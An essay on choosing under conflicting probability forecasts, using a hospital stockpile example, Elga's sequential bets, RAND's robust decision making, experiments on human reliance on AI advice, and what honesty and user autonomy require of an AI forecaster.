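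Interval dominance drops an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. It often leaves too many options to settle a decision, but it is quick. For a hundred options, it requires calculating 200 lowest or highest expected values, while maximality requires 9,900. An assistant could use it to rule out clearly worse plans before comparing the rest.

### Elga's two bets

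Elga's case for exact probabilities rests on the claim that no acceptable rule of this sort exists. The two bets behind it fit the hospital with a change of amounts. An insurer offers two contracts, one straight after the other:

- Contract A pays the hospital $15,000 if there is no outbreak and costs it $85,000 if there is one.
- Contract B costs the hospital $10,000 if there is no outbreak and pays it $90,000 if there is one.

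A hospital that signs both offers gains $5,000 whatever happens. It knows from the start that both are coming, learns nothing between them, and cares only about the money.

Anyone with a single forecast signs at least one contract, because A is worth signing if the chance of an outbreak is below 15%, and B is worth signing if it is above 10%. Under E-admissibility, however, the hospital may refuse A because refusing is best at 25%, and then refuse B because refusing is best at 3%. It then gets nothing, when it could have had a guaranteed $5,000.

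The hospital could run into the same trouble with the stockpile. It might buy the stockpile in June for $1 million, citing the 25% forecast, then sell it back in July for $900,000, citing the 3% forecast, with no new evidence in between. Each decision is best under one of the forecasts, but together they are certain to lose the hospital $100,000.

Elga considers several ways to forbid such sequences and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, so the hospital would value a ticket that pays $100 in an outbreak at exactly $14. But if the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it is odd for it to support an exact price. In the erratum, Elga adds that the midpoint rule has an even worse problem, since someone who follows it may bet in ways that no rational person with exact probabilities would.

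Another proposal is that each choice narrows the range of probabilities. By refusing A, the hospital would commit itself to a probability of at least 15%, and it would then have to sign B. Elga objects that making a choice gives no evidence about the world, just as putting on a raincoat gives no evidence that it will rain.

The hospital could also plan to sign B if it refuses A. Or it could treat refusing both contracts as irrational, even though each refusal alone is allowed. Elga replies to both proposals that contract B has the same consequences whether or not the insurer ever offered A. If the hospital cares only about money, it has no reason to treat B differently because of what happened with A.

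### What defenders of ranges reply

One reply is that maximin avoids the trap if the hospital thinks ahead. If it has signed A, signing B as well brings a sure $5,000, while holding A alone has a worst expected value of −$10,000, at 25%. So it would sign B. If it has refused A, signing B has a worst expected value of −$7,000, at 3%, so it would refuse B too. The hospital can foresee this when it is offered A, so it is choosing between a sure $5,000 and nothing, and it signs A.

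Elga conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves it more generally, for people who know that they will choose rationally later, remember what they chose, and keep the same range of probabilities. Chandler also proves that E-admissibility allows even these people to refuse both bets, so the reply defends maximin but not its more permissive rivals.

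Elga points out that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. For example, the antibody survey turns an agreed 8% into a range of 4% to 12%, whatever it finds. Before the survey, the hospital expects to lose $0.8 million by not buying. Afterwards, a hospital that follows maximin will buy, at a cost of $1 million. Because it can predict this, it should be willing to pay up to $200,000 to have the survey cancelled. Paying for that seems at least as strange as refusing both contracts.

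Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, raises a different objection to the reply. People without an exact probability often decide on a whim. They may take a bet at ten o'clock and refuse the same bet five minutes later, having learned nothing new. Such people can't predict what they will do about contract B, so they can't reason backwards from it. The objection fits a person who wavers, but it seems less damaging for an institution. A hospital board can adopt maximin in writing, and an assistant can apply it the same way each time. Mahtani would object that a fixed rule takes away the freedom that makes ranges attractive, but the board may not mind losing it.

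Others accept that refusing both contracts can be rational. Levi held that nobody has to base two separate choices on the same probability. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality demands, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga's argument, if it worked, would also rule out goods that nobody can rank against each other, because any such pair causes trouble in sequences of choices. Few people conclude from that trouble that every good must have an exact value.

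The hospital can avoid this problem in practice, without settling the philosophical question, by applying its rule to whole plans. "Refuse both contracts" is worse than "sign both" under every forecast, so even E-admissibility excludes it when the hospital compares the two plans. Elga's bettor can't choose between whole plans this way, because the offers come one at a time and nothing commits the bettor to following a plan. Hospitals usually can, by having one committee review related purchases together and requiring new evidence before anyone reverses its decisions. An assistant that reports a range to a user facing a series of related decisions should suggest the same approach.

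### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

All these rules assume a fixed list of options. Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts from the plans and tries to improve them. Its roots go back to the early 1980s, when RAND was investing heavily in computer simulations of combat. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged supporters of the simulations to predict the coming war. The supporters declined, saying the models provided insight, not predictions. Robust decision making justifies that answer by using models to find the conditions under which a plan would fail.

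The analysts first agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the available plans, the uncertainties, and a model that connects them. They run each plan through many possible futures and record the ones in which it misses the goals. They then use a statistical search to look for the few conditions that best separate the failures from the successes. Those conditions become the scenarios, and the decision-makers revise the plan to deal with them before the analysts test it again. For the Colorado River, analysts tested the current management plan and hundreds of alternative responses against 24,000 possible futures. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal protection among the method's current uses.

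The hospital can do a small version by hand. Suppose a supplier will reserve a stockpile for a fee of $0.1 million, and the hospital will pay the other $1 million if the new strain reaches the country. The weak point is delivery. If the supplies arrive after the outbreak, the hospital has paid for them and still bears the full loss. The table gives the regret of each plan in four futures, in millions of dollars:

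| Future | Buy now | Do not buy | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past repeats (3%) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Current spread continues (8%) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The new strain takes hold (25%), delivery on time | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| The new strain takes hold (25%), delivery late | 0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Suppose the hospital wants a plan that is never more than $0.4 million worse than the best one. Buying now fails this test if the past repeats, and not buying fails it if the new strain takes hold. Reserving fails only if the new strain takes hold and the delivery is late. The experts can't resolve whether the strain will escape immunity, so the hospital can focus on the delivery risk instead. Its purchasing department can ask the supplier for a delivery guarantee or keep a few weeks' supplies as a bridge.

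### Do the probabilities come back unstated?

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether the appeal of such plans depends on probabilities that the method is supposed to avoid. Reserving succeeds in three of the four futures, but counting futures treats them as equally likely. If the analyst split late delivery into two futures, one with a strike and one with a closed border, reserving would succeed in only three out of five. The choice of futures also reflects a judgement of likelihood. The analyst includes a late supplier but leaves out one that disappears with the fee, presumably because that seems too unlikely to include.

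Mogensen and Thorstad also question the aim of finding a plan that is good enough, when the hospital could look for the best plan and count robustness among its merits. The $0.4 million limit illustrates this concern, because it has no basis in the forecasts. With a limit of $0.7 million, buying now would pass in every future and the search would end. Minimax regret also favours buying now, since its largest regret is $0.7 million, compared with $2.6 million for reserving. The method leaves the hospital to decide how bad an outcome it can accept.

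The complaint about hidden probabilities applies most when analysts report only how many futures a plan survives. They can weaken it by naming the conditions under which the plan fails and asking how likely those conditions would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the chance of an outbreak is 8% unless the new strain takes hold, and one delivery in ten is late. If we ignore the case in which the strain arrives but immunity holds, reserving has an expected cost of $0.9 million without the strain and $1.35 million with it. Reserving is the cheapest of the three plans if the strain has between an 8% and a 22% chance of taking hold. The hospital should do nothing if the chance is lower and buy now if it is higher. Experts who can't agree on the exact chance may still agree on which of these three ranges it falls in.

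## How people act on one forecast, a range or several

When its forecasts differ, the hospital could choose using maximin, minimax regret or one of the other decision rules. People who see several forecasts rarely follow any one rule exactly, and how an assistant presents its findings can change what they do.

### Seven forecasts for the alpacas

Some of the most direct evidence comes from the alpaca task, in which blankets are worth sending once the chance of a freezing night reaches 20%. Sarma and colleagues drew each forecast as a curve showing the chance that the night would be colder than each temperature. Participants could read the chance of freezing from the curve's height at 32°F.

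The 156 participants in the first experiment each made 18 decisions with a single forecast, then 12 with seven forecasts, which the researchers attributed to seven reliable agencies. Of these participants, 80 saw the seven forecasts as separate curves. The other 76 saw only their range, drawn as a band between the lowest and highest curves.

The two displays led to almost the same choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average weight on the best case was 0.26 with separate curves and 0.23 with the band. Someone who averaged the forecasts would be near 0.5, so people leaned well toward the worst case. A hospital that weighted its 3% to 25% range this way would act as if the chance of an outbreak were 19% or 20%, and would buy the stockpile.

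People's explanations differed more than their choices did. With the band, 32 people said they mainly used the worst-case edge and 13 said they used the middle. With separate curves, 20 said they used the worst case, 23 said they used the average or median, and ten said they went by where most of the curves were.

With a single forecast, participants made the opposite mistake. On average, they sent blankets only when the chance of freezing reached 31%, well above the threshold. Many thought they were being careful, and one called sending blankets at about 40% or higher the "most conservative and safe choice". So people paid most attention to the worst forecast but acted only when it was quite bad.

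Because of these two tendencies, whether the hospital buys could depend on the format of the answer. Suppose its managers misjudge their 10% threshold by the same factor, measured in odds, as the participants misjudged theirs. They would then buy only if the chance were at least about 17%. They would not buy on a single forecast of 12%, although buying costs less on average, but they would buy if given the range. Nobody has tested this with hospital managers. But a single forecast clearly helps less when users don't know their own threshold, and an assistant could easily work it out by asking what each outcome would cost.

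The experiment can't show whether several forecasts lead to better or worse decisions than one. Participants believed all their choices counted toward a bonus, but the researchers did not score the choices people made using several forecasts, because doing so would have required deciding how likely each forecast was to be right. The researchers also never showed anyone the seven forecasts pooled into one.

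### One forecast that stands apart

In a second experiment, with 142 participants, 19 forecasts were close together and one was far from the rest. People mostly disregarded the lone forecast when it was the reassuring one, giving the best case an average weight of 0.14. That weight rose to 0.64 when the lone forecast was the alarming one. The two extremes were the same in both cases, but people made very different choices depending on which extreme the other forecasts were near.

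On average, people gave the alarming outlier more weight than if they had counted all twenty forecasts equally, which would have put a weight of about 0.81 on the best case. But participants varied widely. About 39% put a weight above 0.8 on the best case, which suggests that they gave the outlier little or no attention, while about 31% put a weight below 0.5 on it and leaned toward the outlier. With a range of 3% to 25%, the first group would act as if the chance were below 7.4% and the second as if it were above 14%. If they all knew the 10% threshold, the two groups would make opposite decisions from the same chart.

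A band avoids this effect because it looks the same wherever the other forecasts lie. Sarma and colleagues suggest using a band when the clustering should not influence the decision. That would be sensible if 19 of the hospital's analyses shared one dataset and one model. But if the 19 teams had worked independently, a band would hide agreement that the hospital ought to know about. A sentence about how independent the analyses are might help the hospital more than either picture, but the experiment didn't test this.

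### How researchers measure reliance

Most research on AI advice uses questions that have a right answer. Participants answer alone, see the AI's recommendation, and then give a final answer. Overreliance is the share of cases in which people who were right at first switch to an AI's wrong answer. Underreliance is the share in which people who were wrong at first reject the AI's right answer. An adviser that everyone ignores causes no overreliance, so a format that reduces overreliance is an improvement only if people still accept good advice.

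Researchers can measure how far people move their forecasts toward the advice. If a manager's own estimate is 5%, the assistant says 12% and the manager settles on 9%, the advice had a weight of 4/7, or 57%. Judging whether that was too much requires many forecasts, because it depends on whether people who give the assistant that much weight get better Brier scores.

Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for either measure. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises research that includes a case in which reliance rose in complex and uncertain tasks while trust stayed the same. In another, radiologists rated advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI but relied on it just as much.

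Some apparent underreliance may also be reasonable. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a forecaster who knows that an AI's forecasts contain some information but not how much. When the forecaster's errors and the AI's tend to go in the same direction, using the AI is certain to help only if

shared error < least possible link between the AI's forecasts and the truth × share of noise in the forecaster's own forecasts

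Here the shared error and the link with the truth are both covariances, which measure how much two quantities move together. If the link is at least 0.5, a forecaster whose own forecasts are 40% noise can be sure of gaining from the AI only if the shared error is below 0.2. For an expert whose forecasts are only 10% noise, it must be below 0.05. Better forecasters therefore find it harder to be sure of gaining from an AI of unknown quality. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated on real forecasting questions. Asking the models to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. A forecaster who knew the AI's record on similar questions would not have this difficulty and could gain from any new information it offered.

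### Confidence that users read into an answer

Users who see only an answer and an explanation tend to think the model knows more than it does. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' confidence in their own answers with people's confidence in those answers, and found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy much better. On multiple-choice questions, people mainly erred by expecting too many correct answers. When the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people judged its accuracy better. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. Scenario sets could have the same effect because they take more words than a single number.

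In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. For the hospital, a link to the analysis behind the 25% may be more useful than a fluent paragraph defending it.

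AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement about 16 percentage points less often when they had access to AI advice. Their confidence rose by 46 points, while the share of their answers that were correct fell by about 18 percentage points. Raising the stakes reduced the increase in confidence by about ten points but did not significantly change how often people withheld judgement. This matters to a hospital that will pay for more surveillance only once it recognises that a question is open.

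Overreliance on an AI seems to fall when it admits uncertainty in plain words. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, cite earlier work that found this effect for first-person statements of uncertainty when people were looking up facts. But such statements describe the AI's own uncertainty, so a hospital told "I'm not sure, but 12%" wouldn't learn that three teams disagree about a new strain.

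### Several AI answers side by side

An assistant that shows several answers makes disagreement visible to users. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each 70% accurate. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again.

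In two of the three tasks, people gave better answers with three AI advisers than with one. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. People with three advisers had more information and could also see the disagreement, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. To find out whether seeing the disagreement helped, researchers would have to compare showing people all three answers with showing them only the majority answer.

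The results on reliance are more revealing. The table shows how often people who initially disagreed with most of the three AIs switched to the majority's answer:

| Task | AIs unanimous and right | AIs unanimous and wrong | Two against one, majority right | Two against one, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

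One dissenting AI roughly halved overreliance, but it reduced the acceptance of good advice almost as much. In every row, people switched about as often when the majority was wrong as when it was right. Dissent made people less responsive to the AIs but not much better at telling good advice from bad. The comparison is imperfect because the disagreements arose naturally, probably on harder cases. In the five-AI groups, people's accuracy improved after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split, and some participants said disagreement confused them.

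It helps that the hospital's staff can examine the reason given for each of the conflicting forecasts. Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs also gave reasons, but these were only short statements about features such as age and occupation, and participants had little way to check which AI had used those features well.

People can also combine forecasts quite evenly. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 people to forecast numbers for a fictional city. When two AI forecasts appeared together, people gave a weight of about 0.35 to their own first estimate, 0.37 to one AI and 0.28 to the other. A manager who started at 5% and applied these weights to forecasts of 8% and 25% would end up at about 12% or 13%, depending on which forecast got the larger weight. People in the alpaca task may therefore have leaned strongly toward the worst case because they had to choose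 an action with an obvious bad outcome. When participants in the city game had to take an extra step to get the second AI's forecast, some never tried and others tried without success. If an assistant puts its scenarios behind a link, some users will probably not see them.

### One treatment or two to three options

In an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors made somewhat better decisions when an AI gave them one recommendation than when it gave several. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases and asked how to manage each patient's fluids and blood pressure for the next four hours. One group saw the treatment the AI ranked best, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw options to avoid.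 Five specialists had already rated all the possible treatments.

| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The 8.4-point gap between giving one recommendation and giving several options was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and no group did significantly better than physicians without advice. Only the difference between giving one recommendation and listing options to avoid was clear. Still, the results don't support the researchers' expectation that leaving physicians more choice would protect them from bad advice.

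Physicians seem to have treated the single recommendation as a proposal to challenge. When it was poor, they tended to choose a treatment one step away, such as the same amount of fluid with a different drug plan, and that treatment was often among the best. When the AI gave several options, physicians moved toward them whether they were good or bad. One complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The experiment used only six cases, so the benefit of a single recommendation may depend on the best treatment often being one step from it.

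These physicians chose between treatments, which is different from reading several forecasts of one event. A doctor given a list of treatments has to work out why they differ, whereas a reader of a good scenario set can see what each forecast assumes. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the simplest advice first and letting users open the alternatives. For the hospital, that would mean showing 12% first, with the three analyses available underneath. This would suit a busy manager, but someone who read only the first line would not learn that the teams disagree.

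### When the assistant declines to answer

An assistant can also withhold a forecast when it has little evidence. If it is poor at recognising its own mistakes, though, this can mean withholding many correct answers too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as that of typical current models. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

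Declining to answer some questions also affects how people treat the answers they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight financial decisions. One group got advice on all eight. For the other group, the AI withheld its advice on two decisions in the middle, after instructions explaining that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. The researchers then measured how often people accepted the AI's suggestion on the last two decisions:

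| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between the two kinds of participant, but the fall among non-experts could easily be due to chance. Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less receptive to advice, rather than made them more receptive. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but went from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. The researchers attribute this to the effort of checking one recommendation after another. But they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the experts' increase, so most of it remains unexplained.

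The experiment doesn't test overreliance, because the AI's advice was always sound. The AI also abstained at random, so its abstentions didn't indicate how good its advice was. If a hospital's epidemiologists would otherwise stop reading the assistant's forecasts, occasional abstention might help keep their attention, but a small clinic with no epidemiologist might lose help it needed.

Clinicians say that whether they want an unsure AI to present several options depends on why it is unsure. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs, mostly from one university hospital system. When the AI was unsure because several drugs were defensible and the evidence favoured none of them, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing drugs with the AI's relative confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data. When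 the AI was unsure because its training data contained few similar patients, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9% wanted only the clinical data.

The distinction makes sense for the hospital. Three published analyses that disagree are like the competing drugs, so a set of scenarios would be appropriate. A pathogen unlike anything in the assistant's data is like the unusual patient, and a range based on that data could look more informative than it is. But clinicians in the survey were only reporting what they want. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who got competing options chose no better than they did alone, and some disliked having them.

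### Point, range and conflicting experts

None of these experiments showed users the same AI research as a single forecast, a range and a set of scenarios and then scored their decisions. The nearest test used human experts. Cabantous and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. In some cases the experts agreed on one probability, in others they agreed only on a range, and in the rest each gave a different exact probability. Insurers charged more when the experts gave a range or disagreed than when they agreed on one probability. Disagreement raised prices more than an agreed range did for floods and hurricanes, but less for fires.

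The two kinds of spread can lead professionals to different decisions, and neither is always more alarming. The higher prices are consistent with ambiguity aversion, but they don't show that the insurers decided badly, since an insurer may have good reason to charge more for disputed risks. The conflicting experts gave only numbers, so a set of scenarios that explains why they disagree might produce a different result.

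Giving a range may not reduce people's trust in an assistant much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 5,780 people, using figures such as unemployment. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words instead of numbers. However, these ranges were for quantities, and a range for a probability may be harder to understand. The study also measured what people thought of the figures, not whether they made better decisions with them.

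Users may still pick the end of a range that suits them. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found that people's worldviews and motives influenced which values within a range they considered most likely. The effect weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A finance director who wants to save $1 million could read "3% to 25%" as "probably about 3%", while the head of infection control could read it as "possibly 25%". The alpaca experiments are a poor guide to this problem because their participants had no departmental interests to protect. An assistant could leave less room for such selective readings by listing all three estimates with their assumptions.

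## What honesty and the user's autonomy require

An assistant answering the hospital has to decide how much of the disagreement to show and whether to add its own view. Two leading developers have published documents on how their models should behave, and parts of both are relevant to this choice.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's Model Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values. The two most relevant here are honesty and supporting human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model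 may take a side when someone asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), quotes a warning against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and help them reflect.

An earlier version gave more specific advice on uncertainty. In it, OpenAI (2025) listed expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves among the ways to limit harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI told the model to mention uncertainty whenever it should affect what the user does, and to avoid hedges that only protect the model from blame. It also ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking works for questions of fact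 but is little help with the hospital's question, because a forecast of 12% is neither right nor wrong when the assistant gives it. Mowshowitz compared the new text with an older one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as playing a crucial role in training Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, meaning that it acknowledges uncertainty and conveys neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also present balanced perspectives on contested questions and protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions. It should not give vague answers to avoid controversy, which the constitution calls "epistemic cowardice". One reason for such strict honesty standards, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people will need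 to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems grow more capable and influential.

Neither document settles whether the hospital should get one forecast or a spread, but each rules out some answers in both formats. A bare "12%" may convey more confidence than the assistant has, and "somewhere between 1% and 60%" may convey less. Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users can change, so a hospital that wants a particular format can ask for it. Constantin notes that OpenAI's models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so what a user gets may differ from what the company wants.

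### False precision

An assistant can honestly give one number. If it expects an outbreak with 12% probability, "I'd put it at about 12%" truthfully states its judgement. The number misleads when the assistant presents that judgement as a measurement, for example by writing "Current data indicate an outbreak risk of 12.0%." Three teams got 3%, 8% and 25% for this hospital, and the assistant chose to average them, so the data alone don't support that sentence. The assistant could truthfully write almost the same sentence about the second hospital, where the 12% comes from 120 outbreaks in 1,000 comparable hospital-years.

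The extra digit barely improves accuracy. Someone who believes p and reports q raises their expected Brier score by (p − q)², so rounding 12.4% to 12% adds 0.000016. A reader may also take the decimal place as a sign of careful measurement, so the assistant should usually leave it out. Rounding 12% further to "about 10%" would add only 0.0004, but the forecast would then fall exactly on the hospital's threshold and leave the hospital without advice.

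Vague words are a poor way to avoid false precision because readers interpret them differently. In a test that Richards Heuer describes in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), 23 NATO officers read sentences that differed only in their expressions of probability and gave a percentage for each. They broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most other phrases. A hospital could take "unlikely" to mean 5% or 25%, and the two readings lead to opposite decisions.

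A good forecasting record can also lead users to trust a forecast too much. The best AI systems score 68.8 on ForecastBench, almost level with superforecasters. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this is much better than guessing but far from certainty, since a forecaster could get the same score by giving 68.8% to events that all happened and 31.2% to events that did not.

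### Evasive breadth

The opposite fault is to give a range that hides the assistant's own estimate. Suppose the assistant thinks 12% is the best estimate, knows that the hospital's threshold is 10%, and says only that experts put the chance between 3% and 25%. The statement is true, but the hospital doesn't learn that the assistant would buy. Anthropic's constitution counts false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing as deception, and this answer comes close to that.

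A range can also protect the assistant from being proved wrong. If an outbreak occurs, the assistant can point to the 25%, and if none occurs, to the 3%. Developers have a commercial reason to like such answers, because a customer who loses $10 million after a confident forecast will complain more than one who got a noncommittal answer. This incentive is stronger when more is at stake, which is also when the hospital most needs a clear estimate.

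An assistant with no good reason to prefer one team's analysis can honestly report a range as wide as 3% to 25%, but an assistant that thinks the historical team is clearly wrong would be evasive if it included the 3% out of politeness. One way to tell the difference is to ask what the assistant would do if it faced the hospital's costs and ran the purchasing system itself. If it would place the order, it has a view about which side of 10% the chance is on and should share that view with a hospital that asks. If it really is undecided, it should be able to name the question its decision depends on.

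### If the model has no single probability

These tests assume that the assistant has a view to report. It may not have a settled one, because a model's probability can change with the wording of the question or from one run to the next. Suppose the model's answers to the hospital's question follow a bell curve with an average of 12% and a standard deviation of 2 points. About one run in six would then give less than 10%. If many hospitals in the same position each asked once, about a sixth would be told, by chance, that they should keep their money.

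It is not obvious what honesty requires of such a model. If an honest forecast has to report an existing belief, the model has nothing to report, and giving an exact number suggests that it does. But people often form a number only when asked, as someone might who has never thought about the chance of an outbreak, and listeners don't usually call that dishonest. They do expect the person to give the same answer to the same evidence five minutes later and to accept being judged by it. A model that can't do this isn't lying, but its user will wrongly rely on it to be consistent.

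The assistant can avoid most of the difficulty by saying how it got the number. "Giving the three analyses equal weight, I get 12%" is true whatever the model believes, if it believes anything. This fits Höltgen's account, in which every probability is the output of a method. If the assistant's answers still vary from run to run, it should average them and mention the variation when the answers fall on both sides of the hospital's threshold. The hospital can still ask why the analyses deserve equal weight, so the assistant needs a reason for that too.

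### Who should choose how cautious to be

The main autonomy argument for reporting a spread is that a single forecast partly makes the user's decision. Whether the assistant pools forecasts by the mean or the median affects the purchase in the same way as a change in the hospital's caution would, but the hospital never sees that choice. A spread returns the choice to the people who will live with the result. It also leaves a record of who made it. If a hospital board decides to guard against the 25% scenario, patients and funders can question the board about that decision, which they can't do if the caution came from a line of code.

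Harford adds that making a forecast can be worth more to people than receiving one. Someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking involved in drafting it, and a scenario exercise is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through a problem together. The psychologists Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. These are good reasons for people to do some forecasting, but weaker reasons for an assistant to report a spread, because a manager who reads a table of three forecasts has done no more forecasting than one who reads "12%". To give the hospital this benefit, an assistant would ask the staff for their own estimate and reasons before giving its own.

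The argument for a single forecast is that people can use their autonomy to ask for a judgement. Patients often ask a doctor, "What would you do?", and a doctor who replies with a list of options has not respected that choice. The manager of a small clinic with no epidemiologist may be in the same position, and giving them a spread means that the person least able to weigh the analyses has to do it.

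Much of this conflict disappears if the assistant gives its view without imposing it. The manager can reject "I would buy", and is better able to do so if the assistant has given its reasons. Under OpenAI's Spec, as Mowshowitz reads it, the model should warn people when they are making a mistake and then let them make it. On this account, the assistant can form a view without threatening anyone's agency, but acting on that view without telling the user would threaten it.

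The case is harder when the user asks for "just the number". If the assistant gives only the number, it leaves out that the evidence is disputed and the purchase depends on it, which the user would probably want to know. But refusing to give a number until the user has read about the dispute would be paternalistic. The assistant could instead say "12%, though experts disagree enough to change your decision", which adds eight words and lets the user ask for more or move on.

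### The same number for every hospital

A human adviser's mistake affects a few clients, but a popular assistant may give the same mistaken forecast to everyone who asks. Anthropic's constitution says that copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes add up.

Correlation between users' mistakes does not change how many they make on average, so it matters only when one user's mistake makes another's worse. Suppose an outbreak is about to hit a region of 100 hospitals, each with a 30% chance of having wrongly decided not to stockpile supplies, and a supplier can fill 40 urgent orders. If the hospitals' errors are independent, about 30 will need urgent supplies and the supplier can almost always serve them all. If all the hospitals followed the same assistant's forecast, there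 is a 70% chance that none need urgent supplies and a 30% chance that all 100 do and 60 get nothing. On average, 30 hospitals need urgent supplies in either case, but the number that get nothing averages 18 with the shared forecast and close to zero with independent errors.

Even an assistant that was wrong 10% of the time would leave an average of six hospitals with nothing, more than among the independent hospitals, which were wrong three times as often. But if the supplier had no limit, or if each hospital's loss had no effect on the others, everyone should prefer the more accurate assistant.

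A spread only partly reduces the problem. Hospitals that see 3%, 8% and 25% will choose different levels of caution, so some will buy. But if all three analyses overlook the same danger, every hospital will too. And if most managers lean toward the worst case, as people did in the alpaca task, they will again make similar decisions. The assistant also can't honestly create variety by giving different hospitals different numbers, because most would get a number it doesn't believe. It could instead tell each hospital that others are probably receiving the same advice and that urgent supplies may run short.

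It also matters who controls the forecast. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours AI that many people can access and help shape over AI that a few people control. Wide access doesn't by itself prevent everyone from relying on one company's forecast. Harford finds the prospect of accurate forecasts from systems run by the world's most powerful companies "not wholly reassuring", because people often make predictions in order to shape the future. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who goes further and says that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to make them be there. In the hospital's case, a widely repeated forecast of 25% could cause a rush of orders and a shortage even if no outbreak followed. Publishing the reasons with the number offers some protection, because outsiders can then check it.

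### Should risk probabilities inform policy?

Governments face a more serious version of the hospital's problem when they ask about risks with no precedent. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the two main grounds for using a forecast in policy are a record of similar events, as with car accidents, and well-tested theory, as with asteroid impacts. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have neither, so they are personal judgements expressed as numbers. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and on this view these estimates don't provide such reasons.

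Scoring helps little with very small probabilities. If the right figure is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, the expected Brier penalty for the error is less than 0.0001, too small to detect in any realistic record. Yet the higher figure could justify a hundred times as much spending. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent score and still be badly wrong about the risks for which governments most want a number.

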